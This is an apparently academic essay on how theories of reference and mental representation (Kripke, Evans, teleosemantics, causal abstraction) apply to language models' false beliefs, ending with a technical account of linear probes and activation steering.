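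Davidson's argument might show only that we couldn't find out what such a person was thinking about. Interpretationists go further and hold that there is no fact about what a system believes or refers to beyond what the best interpretation of its behaviour attributes to it. If no good interpretation attributes beliefs about the earth to the ancient, he has none. A causal theorist can answer that an interpreter can also use the history of the ancient's word as evidence. If he learned it from people who used it for the ground they walked on, that history connects the word to the earth, whatever he thought about its shape. Davidson later came closer to this view in *A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge* (1983), where he said that in the simplest cases an interpreter has to take the object of a belief to be its cause.

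Luke's case seems to be a problem for Davidson only if charity is applied to each name separately. Luke's sentence would be true if "Peano" meant Gödel, so an interpreter using that method would conclude that he means Gödel. But charity applies to everything Luke says and does. He is right about a great deal, including what a proof is, when 1931 was, and how people use names. He also expects other people to mean the same person by "Peano" as he does. If a friend told him that Peano taught in Turin, he would add this to what he thinks he knows about the person who proved the theorem. Taking him to mean Gödel would make his one sentence true, but it would make his conversations hard to make sense of.

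Richard Grandy made a related criticism of charity in *Reference, Meaning, and Belief* (1973). Paul arrives at a party and says that the man with a martini is a philosopher. The man in front of him is drinking water from a martini glass and isn't a philosopher. The party's only martini drinker is a philosopher, but he is out in the garden, where Paul can't see him. Paul's remark would be true of the man in the garden, but almost anyone would take it as a mistake about the man in front of him. Grandy suggested that interpreters should look for beliefs the speaker could understandably have, given his situation. Luke's belief easily meets this standard, since he read it in an article.

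Interpretationism can allow total error about one person if the speaker is right about enough else. A language model that is wrong about Peano but reliable on most subjects is much like Luke. Interpretationism treats general error differently. Suppose someone trains a model only on text in which a program has swapped "hot" and "cold" throughout. The model outputs "ice is hot" and "boiling water is cold", and gives good advice on cooking once you swap the words back. An interpretationist would say that its "hot" means cold and that its beliefs about temperature are accurate. A causal theorist might say that "hot" still means hot, because that is what it meant to the people who wrote the original text. The model's outputs about temperature would then be systematically false.

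### Priestley's air

Scientists have often introduced terms as part of a false theory, so the history of science provides examples of terms that refer to real things despite serious errors in the beliefs about them. In the 1770s, Joseph Priestley heated the red calx of mercury, now called mercury oxide, and collected the gas it gave off. According to the lecture slides *Chemical Revolution*, candles flared in the gas, charcoal glowed brighter, and mice stayed conscious longer than in ordinary air. Priestley believed that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, which the surrounding air takes up. Things burned so well in the gas that it seemed able to take up more phlogiston than ordinary air, so he called it "dephlogisticated air".

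We now call the gas oxygen, and phlogiston doesn't exist. According to *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher grants that phlogiston theory at first accounted for the evidence about as well as Antoine Lavoisier's rival theory. In Kitcher's view, phlogiston theory failed when chemists paid attention to weights in the 1780s. Burning substances take something in, which makes the products heavier, so they are not simply losing phlogiston.

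As a description, "dephlogisticated air" means air without phlogiston, or with less of it than usual, and on Priestley's understanding of phlogiston it refers to nothing. But if we trace the term back to the gas he collected, it refers to oxygen. Kitcher's solution is to consider each use separately. When Priestley reported breathing the gas, he was referring to the contents of a particular vessel, which was oxygen. The term referred to nothing when he theorised about air that had lost its phlogiston, because there the description determined the reference. On this account, Priestley said true things about oxygen using a term that came from a false theory.

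It is hard to sort Priestley's uses of "dephlogisticated air" into those about the gas in the vessel and those about air without phlogiston. He thought the two were the same thing, so he would normally have meant to talk about both. A sentence such as "dephlogisticated air supports combustion because it lacks phlogiston" seems to belong in both groups. Kitcher's account is most convincing for reports about a sample that Priestley had in front of him.

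Even when such a term refers, that doesn't vindicate the theory. Bishop (2003), in *The pessimistic induction, the flight to reference and the metaphysical zoo*, imagines someone who believes that light consists of conscious beings called Gremlins, which also produce beer in Ecuador. If he asks you to draw the shade because the Gremlins are hurting his eyes, you will understand that he is talking about light, and in that sense his word refers. But Gremlins don't exist, and the success of his request is no evidence that they do.

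Larry Laudan's *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981) argues against the idea that reference explains why theories succeed, mainly in response to Putnam and Richard Boyd. Laudan attributes to Putnam a generous standard under which a theory's term refers if something approximately fits the theory's description. By that standard, "atom" and "electron" refer even in early theories that got a lot wrong. Laudan replies that a theory can meet the standard and still be "massively false", so we shouldn't expect a theory to succeed just because its terms refer. Eighteenth-century atomic theory, for example, did so badly that most chemists gave it up. Theories of light that relied on a non-existent aether, however, led to the accurate and very surprising prediction that a bright spot would appear at the centre of a disc's shadow.

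Clyde Hardin and Alexander Rosenberg responded that "aether" did refer to something real, the electromagnetic field, which now explains much of what the aether was supposed to explain. Laudan (1984), in *Realism without the Real*, objected that this makes reference too easy. Aristotle explained falling by a body's natural place, Descartes by vortices, and Newton by gravity. If filling the same explanatory role is enough for terms to refer to the same thing, all three were referring to gravity. Each was talking about the cause of falling, but Laudan calls this similarity trivial.

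Laudan's complaint about shared explanatory roles applies less well to Kitcher, because Priestley's term had a closer connection to oxygen: he had the gas in a container. But Laudan's main point still applies. We can know that Priestley's word referred to oxygen, and so what his reports were about, without knowing why his theory predicted anything correctly. Similarly, if "Peano" in a language model's output refers to Peano, we can check the answer against facts about him, but we have no reason yet to expect it to be right.

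People can also rely too much on a theory of reference when deciding what exists. In *The Flight to Reference* (1998), Bishop and Stich discuss philosophers who think our everyday theory of beliefs and desires may be radically false. Some of them hold a description theory of reference, conclude that "belief" refers to nothing, and infer that there are no beliefs. William Lycan prefers a causal theory, so he concludes that "belief" refers to some inner state we have been wrong about, and that beliefs exist. Bishop and Stich object that both inferences need an extra premise, that something is a belief exactly when the word "belief" refers to it. Anyone can accept that premise, but neither side has shown that it holds for the relation that side calls reference.

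### How Madagascar moved

Errors can also give a word a new referent, as in a case Evans drew attention to. The history is complicated, and *The Vagaries of Reference* (Michaelson 2022) uses a slightly fictionalised version. "Madagascar" was once a name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo heard it from sailors and meant to use it as they did, but he came to think the place was an island. Mapmakers who relied on his *Travels* drew a large island off the east coast of Africa and gave it that name. Around 1500, the Portuguese captain Diogo Dias was blown off course and came upon the real island. Suppose he looked at his map and called the place "Madagascar". Today the name refers to the island.

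Everyone in the story intended to use the word as his source did, so the causal theory in its simple form implies that "Madagascar" still refers to part of the mainland. Every atlas that calls Madagascar an island would then be wrong. Michael Dummett saw no easy repair. Requiring only that speakers intend to preserve the referent gives the wrong answer, while requiring them to succeed reduces the theory to the tautology that a name keeps its referent as long as it keeps its referent.

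Evans proposed that a name refers to the dominant source of its users' information, not to a stranger who happens to fit it. Cappelen and Dever propose much the same for AI systems. In Evans's example, a young man nicknamed Turnip leaves his village. Decades later a hermit settles nearby, and a few old villagers wrongly decide that he is Turnip. Younger people pick up the name and use it for the hermit. Once the old villagers have died, most of what people say about Turnip comes from the hermit, so the name probably refers to him. But if the stories about the young man mattered a great deal to the younger villagers, they might say, on learning the truth, that the hermit wasn't Turnip after all. In that case the name still refers to the man who left.

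Noonan points out that Evans uses these reactions to decide which source is dominant. Noonan doubts that the proposal really differs from a description theory, since we could use the same reactions to decide which descriptions have the most weight.

Kripke's response, which Noonan also reports, was that a community's habit of using a name for a new thing can override the older intention to follow past usage. On Michael Devitt's view, each use of a name in the presence of a thing counts towards making that thing the name's referent, so enough uses of "Madagascar" around the island eventually outweigh the earlier uses for the mainland. Michaelson objects that this view requires saying how much each use counts. He also dislikes the result that Dias's crew might have spent months on the island saying false things about the mainland.

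Michaelson proposes instead that later events help determine whether an earlier use of a name was a mistake or the start of a new practice. Louis Armstrong's improvised vocals on "Heebie Jeebies" count as the first scat singing partly because other singers took up the style. Dias's use of "Madagascar" began a new practice because people went on using the name to coordinate their thoughts and actions around the island. If they had noticed the error and dropped the name, his use would have been an ordinary mistake. Michaelson adds that Dias may have been taking part in the old practice and the new one at once, in which case his word had no single referent.

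To explain why "Madagascar" changed its reference and "Gödel" didn't, John Burgess's *Madagascar revisited* (2014) distinguishes beliefs about a particular thing from beliefs about whatever fits a description. People had beliefs about the island itself, because they or their informants had been there. Kripke's speaker has never come across Schmidt and merely believes that someone proved the theorem. Noonan replies that contact with the new thing can't be essential, because people can also introduce a name by description, as Le Verrier may have done with Neptune. That is a fair point about what is possible, but contact still seems to be a large part of what happened with "Madagascar".

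### When a model's error could become a truth

These cases raise the question of whether a model's false beliefs about one thing might become true beliefs about another if the model learns from enough false text.

How much false belief reference can survive depends first on where the falsehoods came from. Suppose a model's training text is full of invented stories in which Peano composed operas and swam the English Channel. The stories aren't drawn from anyone else's life, so the name has no other person to refer to, however many of them the model learns. At worst, the name might gradually become that of a fictional character, as "Saint Nicholas" did on its way to becoming "Santa Claus".

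Now suppose that a program has put Peano's name into thousands of accurate biographies of Gödel. Gödel is then another candidate for what the model's word "Peano" refers to. If the word came to refer to him, "Peano proved incompleteness" would change from a false belief about Peano to a true one about Gödel. But if the model had kept the belief that Peano taught in Turin, that belief would change from true to false. The model would look more accurate after the shift only if more of its beliefs came from Gödel's life than from Peano's.

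On the weighted description theory, the shift happens when the beliefs that fit Gödel have more than half the weight. Evans would look for the dominant source and identify it by asking how users of the name would react to the facts. One could try this with a model by telling it that its sources had mixed up two men and seeing whether it withdraws its claim about the theorem or its claim about the job in Turin. But its answer might change with the wording of the prompt, and then the test would not identify a dominant source.

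Kripke and Michaelson would look beyond the model to how people use the name. People who ask a chatbot about Peano mean Peano, and they will check the answer against what is known about him. As long as they use the name this way, and the model's word belongs to the same practice, no number of altered biographies makes its sentence true. This seems the better view of words in a public language, because a model's false beliefs shouldn't change the meaning of a name it shares with millions of people. A popular model could still change what a name refers to, as Polo did. If enough readers learned about "Peano" only from its answers, and went on to use the name for the man who proved incompleteness and starved himself in Princeton, the name might eventually become Gödel's in their community.

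### Where the views part

All of these views allow scattered mistakes. If a model is right about Peano's country, career and work in logic, and wrong only about the theorem, its word "Peano" can refer to him on any of these views, provided it meets their other conditions for reference. They can also agree that the reference of "Madagascar" has fully shifted to the island once people's information, intentions and shared practice all concern the island.

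Theories of reference give different answers when a speaker's beliefs point to one thing and the history of the word points to another. Luke refers to Gödel according to the weighted theory without causal descriptions, but to Peano according to Kripke's picture and causal descriptivism. Davidson can also accept that Luke refers to Peano, because Luke is right about so much else. Evans's answer depends on whether Luke, once he learned the truth, would say that he had been wrong about Peano.

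If a system were wrong about almost everything, Davidson would deny that it had false beliefs about our world and would look for another reading of its words. A causal theorist would allow that almost all of its beliefs about our world could be false, as long as its words still connected it to the things people used them for. When a word's reference is changing, as that of "Madagascar" did, and the new practice has not yet replaced the old one, Michaelson would say that the word has a referent relative to each practice, and that it may be impossible to say which of them the speaker has got wrong.

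## What makes an internal state about one thing and not another

Ruyant's *What do Large Language Models Represent?* uses a map of Lisbon to distinguish misrepresentation from misuse. A map with a street missing misrepresents Lisbon. If you use it to find your hotel in Brussels, you will also go wrong, but that doesn't make it a bad map of Brussels. Similarly, an activation in a language model can misrepresent Peano only if it is about Peano.

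The history of the name "Peano" might connect the model's word to Peano, but it is less clear what would connect an activation to him. Nobody has used an activation's list of numbers to talk about Peano, and the same network, retrained from different random starting values, would probably compute a different list at the same word. Something about how the network developed, or what it does with the activation, has to make the activation about one thing and not another.

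### Faces and electrical outlets

If an internal state is about whatever it correlates with, it is hard to explain how the state could ever be wrong. Suppose that one unit in an image-recognition network, meaning one number in an activation, is high only when a picture contains a face or an electrical outlet, whose holes look a little like eyes and a mouth. We would naturally say that the unit detects faces and sometimes mistakes an outlet for one. But the unit correlates perfectly with the presence of a face or an outlet. If correlation determines what the unit is about, then it is about "face or outlet", and its response to outlets is not an error.

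Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the logical term for claims joined by "or". It affects any theory on which a state is about everything that reliably causes it, because whatever causes an apparent error then counts as part of what the state is about.

Measuring the correlation more precisely doesn't help. The usual measure is mutual information, which *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) defines as I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y). H(X) is the entropy of X, the average surprise at learning its value. H(X|Y) is the average surprise that remains for someone who already knows Y.

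Suppose there are 100 pictures, of which 40 show a face, 10 show an outlet, and 50 show neither, and the unit activates for exactly the 50 that show a face or an outlet. Whether a picture shows a face has an entropy of 0.97 bits. Knowing the unit's value reduces this to 0.36 bits, because four in five of the pictures that activate it show a face and none of the others do. The unit therefore carries 0.61 bits of information about faces. But it carries a full bit about "face or outlet", because its value always determines whether a picture shows one of the two. If a state were about whatever it carried the most information about, the unit would be about "face or outlet" rather than faces.

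*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes someone wearing glasses that flip the image they see. The wearer reaches to the left for an object on the right, and we would naturally say that their visual system has misrepresented where the object is. But their visual states carry as much information about the object's location as before, since each location still produces its own state. Similarly, a unit that was high exactly when a picture contained no face would carry as much information about faces as a perfect detector.

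An internal state can also carry information about several things that occur together, so that information alone doesn't determine which of them the state is about. Baker and colleagues mention neurons in the visual cortex that respond where a bright patch meets a dark one. Such a neuron carries information about edges in the image, boundaries between objects, and small pieces of texture, and it could be about any of these.

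The philosopher Fred Dretske used information to explain representation in a way that allows for error. He held that a state represents what it carried information about at the end of a learning period (Goldstein and Levinstein 2024, *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*). Suppose a unit responds to both faces and electrical outlets, but its training pictures contained no outlets. During training the unit was a perfect guide to faces, so its response to an outlet later is a mistake. One difficulty is that the unit would have responded to outlets during training too, had there been any, so it is unclear why their absence should make the unit about faces alone.

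A model that learned a falsehood in training raises another problem for Dretske. He defines information so that a state carries the information that something is true only if it is certain to be true given that state. No state ever carried the information that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, because he didn't. Dretske could allow that a model believes this only if the belief is made of parts, such as a state about Peano and a state about proving the theorem, each of which carried information about its subject during training.

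### What training selected the state for

Teleosemantics is the view that what a state is about depends on its function, which depends on its history. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping sound, but only pumping is their function, because it explains why animals with hearts survived. A silent heart that pumped well would not be malfunctioning. Similarly, suppose a unit in a neural network responds to both faces and electrical outlets. If training preserved the unit because it helped the network label faces, its function is to detect faces, and its response to outlets is an error even if it occurs reliably.

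In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), Coelho Mollo and Millière apply this approach to language models. The title adapts the "symbol grounding problem", Stevan Harnad's question of how the symbols inside a computer could mean anything apart from what people read into them. Language models compute with vectors instead of symbols, but the same question applies to vectors.

On one account, a state must meet two conditions to be about something in the world. It must carry information about that thing through a causal connection, which can be long and indirect. Evolution, learning or training must also have selected the state because carrying that information helped the system persist or reproduce. The account allows a state to meet both conditions in a system with no mind, understanding or consciousness.

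Text can causally connect a model's internal states to the things they are about, much as it may for the model's words. In a 2023 preprint, Coelho Mollo and Millière compare models to people who know of enriched uranium only from others, but whose thoughts are still about it.

A model's vectors for colors might have the same arrangement as the colors themselves, with orange between red and yellow. This match in structure isn't enough to make the vectors about colors, because such matches are easy to find. A row of vectors that matches the order of the spectrum also matches the order of notes in a musical scale. Structure can help determine what the vectors are about only if something else connects them to colors.

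Their main argument for the condition about history is based on fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Developers use it to make answers more helpful, less harmful and more accurate. Suppose a state remains after this training because it helps the model give true answers about Peano. Whether those answers were true depended on Peano, not just on which words tend to follow his name. If the state later contributes to a false answer about him, it can count as misrepresenting him.

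Teleosemantics also allows a state to be wrong most of the time. Prey animals often react as if a predator were near when there isn't one, because a false alarm harms them much less than a missed predator. If a rabbit runs from a hundred rustles and only one of them is a fox, the state that makes it run has been wrong 99 times. The state can still be about predators, because it exists as a result of the times it was right. Likewise, a model's state could be about Peano even if most of the model's outputs about him are false, provided that the state survived training because it sometimes helped the model produce true ones.

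Coelho Mollo and Millière changed their argument between the preprint and the published paper. In the preprint, they treated predicting the next token as only a model's "proximate" function, which seemed not to be enough to connect the model to the world. Fine-tuning added an "ultimate" function of producing factually correct statements. For models without fine-tuning, they relied on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from its prompt. In their summary of the published paper, they emphasise the selection of internal states and tentatively allow that prediction alone can sometimes be enough to make the connection. Their best example is a model that learns to predict legal moves in a board game and keeps track of the board because this improves its predictions.

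Focusing on internal states helps with the question about Peano. If we know only that a model is supposed to produce true statements, we can say that its sentence about Peano failed, but not which state was about him. Treating prediction as enough to settle what a state is about is riskier, because a model can predict a lot of text about Peano from what people usually write about him. A board-game model, by contrast, can hardly predict legal moves without information about the board.

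### Facts or raters' opinions

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) argues that language models have trouble meeting teleosemantics' condition about history. It claims that before fine-tuning, their activations represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning then directs those activations towards human beliefs rather than the world.

The arithmetic of a common kind of fine-tuning gives this objection some support. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa 2024) describes the steps. People compare answers to the same prompt. Developers train a separate reward model to predict which answer people prefer, then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer answer *w* to answer *l*, the penalty in training the reward model is −ln σ(*r_w* − *r_l*), where *r_w* and *r_l* are its scores for the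 two answers and σ is a function that turns their difference into a number between 0 and 1. The penalty is about 0.13 if the preferred answer scores two points more than the other, and about 2.13 if it scores two points less.

The formula for the reward model's penalty has no term for truth. If the raters think that Peano proved incompleteness and prefer the answer that credits him, scoring that answer higher lowers the penalty. Training will then keep the internal states that help the language model match the raters' opinion. When the model later outputs that Peano proved the theorem, those states are doing what training selected them to do. On this view, the falsehood about Peano is the raters' mistake, and the model would misrepresent something only if it got their beliefs wrong.

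Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that developers often instruct raters to prefer true answers, and that raters' beliefs mostly depend on the facts. A student's marks depend on what her teacher believes, but we don't conclude that she has learned only about the teacher. This seems right when the teacher knows the subject, but when the teacher is wrong, a student who cares only about marks will do best by learning the teacher's errors, and we might well say she is tracking the teacher's opinions.

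A version of the disjunction problem therefore returns. If every face in the training pictures was also a pattern of dark spots in the right places, training preserved the unit as much for detecting such patterns as for detecting faces. Its response to an electrical outlet is a mistake only if its function is to detect faces. Similarly, a state might have helped a model because it carried information about Peano, about what people write about him, or about what raters believe. Training history rules out many candidates for what a state is about, but it may still leave more than one.

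The case that an internal state is about the facts would be stronger if the reward depended on something other than opinion. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which are trained on images, language and records of movement. They argue that some internal states in these systems persist because they help the system choose successful actions. If a robot reaches for a cup and its gripper closes on air, it has failed, whatever anyone thinks about where the cup was. It is harder to think of a similar test for a claim about a dead mathematician.

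### A circuit with one wrong value

Researchers can examine what a network's states do now, even though its history can be hard to reconstruct. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three criteria for an activation to represent a property. The activation must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the activation must be able, at least in principle, to misrepresent the property.

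*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a circuit small enough for us to check all three. It has four inputs, arranged in two pairs. Suppose each input is a photograph of one of two people, coded as 0 or 1. A variable called B₁ is 1 if the faces in the first pair match and 0 otherwise, and B₂ does the same for the second pair. The output is 1, or "alike", if both pairs match or neither does, and 0, or "unlike", otherwise.

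Suppose both pairs match, so the correct output is "alike". We then intervene to set B₁ to "different" without changing the photographs. B₁ is now 0 and B₂ is still 1, so the output becomes "unlike", which is false. The table also shows the case where the second pair differs. In both rows, the faces in the first pair actually match.

| Second pair | Correct output | Output with B₁ set to "different" | Output if the first pair really differed |
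|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | Alike | Unlike | Unlike |
| Differs | Unlike | Alike | Alike |

With the wrong value in B₁, the circuit behaves exactly as it would if the first pair of faces differed. We should expect this if B₁ is about the first pair and misrepresents it. A circuit broken so that its output was random would also make mistakes, but they wouldn't follow this pattern. Changing B₁'s value doesn't make it about some other pair of faces, because the rest of the circuit still uses it as a record of the first pair.

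Geiger and colleagues also show that a neural network can implement the circuit. For a first pair of inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂, one unit computes *x*₁ − *x*₂ and another computes *x*₂ − *x*₁, with any negative result replaced by zero. Both units are zero if the faces match, and exactly one is positive if they don't. B₁ corresponds to whether the two units are equal, not to either unit alone. To make the network treat matching faces as different, we would therefore set one unit to 1 and leave the other at 0.

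What justifies reading the circuit into the network is a relation they call causal abstraction. Let *L* be the network and *H* the circuit. Let *i* be a change to the network, ω(*i*) the corresponding change to the circuit, and τ the translation from the network's values into the circuit's. The relation requires that

τ(Run(*L* with *i*)) = Run(*H* with ω(*i*))

for every change that the translation covers. In other words, you get the same result whether you change the network and translate what happens, or make the corresponding change to the circuit directly. The two therefore agree about what would happen under these changes, and not only about what the network does when left alone.

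They also describe a circuit that gives the same outputs in a different way. Its variable D₁ records whether the first pair matches. Another variable, D₂, computes the whole answer from the four photographs and passes it to the output. D₁ carries as much information about the first pair as B₁ did, but setting it to "different" doesn't change the output. D₁ therefore fails Harding's criterion of use, and a wrong value in it could never explain a wrong answer.

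But we can translate this circuit into the original one, because D₁ has the same value as B₁ and we can recover B₂ by checking whether D₁ and D₂ are equal. The same system could therefore be described either way. On one description, a state about the first pair of faces helps produce the answer, and on the other that state has no effect. Geiger and colleagues warn that lax standards for matching systems to computations could lead us to find too many representations. They suggest that such questions are best explored in connection with generalization and prediction. If a description predicted how a system would behave with new photographs, that would be some reason to prefer it.

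### Does a representation have to be able to be wrong?

According to Yetman, a state represents a feature if it meets four conditions. The state must carry information about the feature, and the system must be able to exploit that information. Exploiting it must enable robust behaviour related to the feature, meaning behaviour that small changes in circumstances don't disrupt. The state must also play a causal role in the mechanism that produces this behaviour. None of these conditions requires that the state be able to misrepresent the feature.

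These conditions rule out many things that a state merely carries information about. Yetman's map of Toronto carries information about the ink available where it was printed. But he uses the map to find his way, which has nothing to do with ink, so the map doesn't represent the ink.

Some philosophers hold that correct representations explain why behaviour succeeds and incorrect ones explain why it fails. Yetman argues against this by imagining that he misuses a map of Toronto. He points its compass rose in the opposite direction to his real compass, and turns right only half the times he should according to the map. He will reliably get lost, but the map is still a map of Toronto.

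This is a good reason not to require success. It also suggests that a model's false answers may not be good evidence that its internal states are false. A model might have accurate states about Peano and still give false answers about him because later layers use those states badly.

But the map in this example could still have been wrong. If the printer had put the railway station on the wrong street, the map would have been wrong about the station, and Yetman would have got lost in a different place. The example is therefore consistent with Harding's criterion, which requires only that a state could be wrong, not that being right leads to success.

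Yetman's conditions also don't solve the disjunction problem without some standard of error. If a robot greets both faces and outlets, the unit that makes it do so plays a causal role in robust behaviour related to "face or outlet". Yetman could accept that the unit represents both "face" and "face or outlet", but then we couldn't say that greeting an outlet was simply a mistake. He doesn't claim to settle whether models represent the world or only text.

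Harding's criterion doesn't solve the problem alone either. If we set the unit high while the robot is looking at a blank wall, the unit will be wrong whether it represents faces or "face or outlet", so this error doesn't show which one it represents. To show that the unit's response to an outlet is also an error, we have to appeal to the robot's task. If the robot's job is to greet people, greeting an outlet is a failure. A language model's task is harder to identify, because it could be to say what is true, to please people, or to continue a text.

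### Representing text or the world

Ruyant asks what a whole language model represents, as one might ask of a map, and considers three kinds of answer. If a map represents whatever it resembles, an inaccurate map of a city may not count as a map of that city at all. If it represents whatever its users intend, a map of Lisbon becomes a map of Brussels whenever someone tries to use it there. Both problems are avoided if norms about how people should use a map determine what it represents, because a map of Lisbon can then be inaccurate or misused and still represent Lisbon.

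He concludes that language models represent a class of "appropriate" text, which their makers construct, and don't directly represent the world. A chatbot's answer is usually an imaginary example of such text, and a person who talks with it is taking part in a fiction. The text can become more than fiction if someone adopts it as their own.

On this view, if its makers want accurate answers, the model that outputs "Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic" can misrepresent what an appropriate answer would be. A person who read the answer and accepted it would be the one with the false belief about Peano. If the makers wanted a convincing imitation of a confused student, the same sentence might be appropriate.

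Even if Ruyant is right about the whole model, some of its internal states might be about Peano. Suppose a program predicts what tomorrow's newspaper will print about the weather, partly by tracking air pressure over the Atlantic. Its output represents the newspaper's text, but one of its internal states could be about the pressure and could be wrong about it.

In a post for The Brains Blog, the philosopher Fintan Mallory asks which parts of a network do the representing. He assumes that networks can come to represent their training data, or more general features of that data. Word embeddings, a model's initial vectors for tokens, are a natural place to test which of the two is represented. Training tends to place tokens that occur in similar contexts near each other. "Peano" and "Dedekind", for example, might be close together because people write similar sentences about them.

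If an embedding represents only the training data, the embedding for "Peano" is about how people use that word. Placing it near "incompleteness" would then be accurate if the two words often appeared together in the training text, even if every sentence containing both was false. Even if the embedding misrepresented how the word is used, it wouldn't be a false belief about Peano. If the embedding represents something more general that explains the data, such as the people and theorems the text is about, it could misrepresent Peano himself. A false belief about him seems more likely to depend on activations in later layers, which reflect the context, but they too might represent only the training data.

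Arai and Tsugawa reject the search for a connection to the world. Their account of language models uses the philosopher Robert Brandom's inferentialism, which explains meaning through the inferences people accept, not through representation. They also propose that truth for language models is a kind of consensus. A false belief about Peano would then presumably be a claim that conflicts with what the relevant community accepts. This works for errors that most people would correct, but it is awkward when the community is wrong. If everyone credited Peano with axioms that Dedekind discovered, a model that did the same would, on this account, have made no mistake.

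In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) accepts that reference involves a connection to the world but doubts that it connects one isolated word or vector to one thing. He proposes that reference depends on a "referential profile", which includes the descriptions, inferences, social uses and habits of correction that together pick out a particular thing. People also draw on perception and memory, which models lack, so Rhee thinks any reference in a model is derivative. Training turns the relations between words in human writing into relations between numbers, and context determines which become active. For example, "Paris" should activate different parts of a model's profile in a sentence about France than in one about Texas.

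On Rhee's account, a false belief about Peano would be a mistaken part of a profile that otherwise picks him out. A model might wrongly connect Peano with incompleteness but also connect him with Turin, the axioms for the natural numbers, and a simplified form of Latin. If you corrected that error, the model would keep the other connections and go on discussing the same man. This plausibly describes ordinary errors, but if most of the profile came from Gödel's life, it might pick out Gödel instead. Rhee accepts that a history of use can connect a word to its referent, so he could still say that the word "Peano" refers to Peano, but he would have more trouble saying the same of the model's activation.

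All of this assumes that a model's states divide the world roughly as we do. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that they may not, because a model's training and standards of success are so different from ours. Suppose a model has a state that responds to any logician whom textbooks credit with a famous result about arithmetic, including both Peano and Gödel, and that this grouping helps it predict text. If we labelled the state "Peano", we would conclude that the model kept mistaking Gödel for Peano, even though the state was accurate about a group for which we have no word.

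## Finding what an internal state tracks

To judge whether a model's internal state about Peano is wrong, researchers first need evidence of what the state is about. They usually start by finding out what it tracks. A state tracks a quantity if it varies when the quantity varies, even if its values are wrong. For example, a clock set an hour fast still tracks the time of day.

### Linear probes

Suppose researchers want to know whether a language model's activations carry information about where cities are. They run each city's name through the model and record the activation *h* at the last token of the name, in a layer of their choice. They also look up each city's latitude, *y*. They then set some cities aside and use the rest to choose a list of weights *w* and a single number *b* that bring

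*w*·*h* + *b*

as close to *y* as possible. The product *w*·*h* multiplies each number in the activation by its own weight and adds up the results. A standard way to choose *w* and *b* is to minimise

Σ(*y*ᵢ − *w*·*h*ᵢ − *b*)² + λ‖*w*‖²

over the training cities. The second term penalises large weights, so that the probe can't easily fit peculiarities of the cities it trains on, and λ sets how strong the penalty is. Finally, the researchers compute *w*·*h* + *b* for the cities they set aside and compare the results with the true latitudes. If the property comes in categories, such as the colour of a disc on a board, the probe computes a score for each category and turns the scores into probabilities.

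A common measure of a probe's success is R², which is 1 minus the probe's total squared error divided by the total squared error from always guessing the average. Suppose four held-out cities have latitudes of 40, 44, 46 and 50 degrees, and the probe's estimates are 41, 43, 47 and 49. The probe's squared errors add up to 4, while those from guessing the average of 45 add up to 52. R² is therefore 1 − 4/52, or about 0.92.

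A high score on held-out cities shows that a weighted sum of the activation's numbers is enough to recover latitude. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) explains why researchers keep probes this simple. An encrypted document and its plain text carry the same mutual information about the document's topic, but the plain text is far more useful to a reader without the key. The paper therefore measures usable information, which depends on which probes we allow. The uncertainty that remains after seeing an activation is the lowest average value of −log *p* that any allowed probe can achieve, where *p* is the probability the probe gives to the right answer. If we allow only linear probes, an encrypted document presumably contains almost no usable information about its topic.

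### When an accurate probe misleads

A probe might compute something the model doesn't. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine a model whose activations record only the moves made so far in a board game. If a probe learned the rules of the game during training, it could work out the position from the moves, even though no state in the model tracked the position.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to test how much a probe can learn by itself. To check a probe for parts of speech, for example, researchers can give every word an arbitrary label, keep it the same in all sentences, and train the same kind of probe to predict it. If the probe does nearly as well with arbitrary labels as with real ones, it can memorise words, and its success with the real labels is weak evidence about the model. Researchers can also keep the original task and replace the trained model with a network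 with random parameters. If the probe does equally well there, the model's training can't explain the result.

A probe may also pick up something that only correlates with the quantity. A model might have one state for being in Italy, another for being in Norway, and so on, but none for latitude. A linear probe could then give each country's state a weight equal to that country's average latitude. It would place every city near the middle of its country, and R² for the whole world would be high, but the latitudes would come from the probe's weights.

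To rule out a correlate like this, researchers can include it as a baseline. They might subtract the score of a probe that sees only the baseline from the score of a probe that sees only the activation. But this can hide what the activation adds. Suppose a word by itself settles its part of speech 90% of the time, and the activation contains only what is needed for the other 10%. A probe on the activation alone would do worse than the baseline, although the activation contains exactly what the baseline lacks. Hewitt and colleagues instead give the probe both and compute

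Perf([*B*; *h*]) − Perf([*B*; 0]),

where *B* is the baseline, *h* is the activation, Perf is the probe's score, and the 0 fills the space where the activation would go. In this example, the difference would be 10 percentage points.

The choice of method affects the results. In ELMo, an early language model, simple subtraction gave the first layer 0.20 bits of information about parts of speech beyond the baseline and the second layer 0.16. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent loss between layers concerned information already available from the word. For cities, the baseline could be each city's country. If adding the activation still improved the predicted latitudes, the activation would have to distinguish places within a country. But conditional probing only rules out correlates that researchers have thought to include in the baseline.

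Finally, the model may never use the information the probe finds, as with the circuit variable that recorded whether two faces matched but had no effect on the output. Researchers have to change the internal state and check whether the output changes to find out whether the model uses it.

### Changing the activation

One kind of intervention moves an activation along the probe's direction, which researchers often call steering. Suppose a probe for latitude gives 45 degrees north for Turin, and the researchers want to see what the model does if the value is 35 degrees south. They run the model on a question about Turin, stop at the layer where they trained the probe, and replace the activation *h* with *h* + α*w*. The probe's new value is

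*w*·(*h* + α*w*) + *b* = (*w*·*h* + *b*) + α‖*w*‖².

They need a change of −80 degrees, so if ‖*w*‖² is 0.5, α must be −160. They then run the remaining layers and look at the output.

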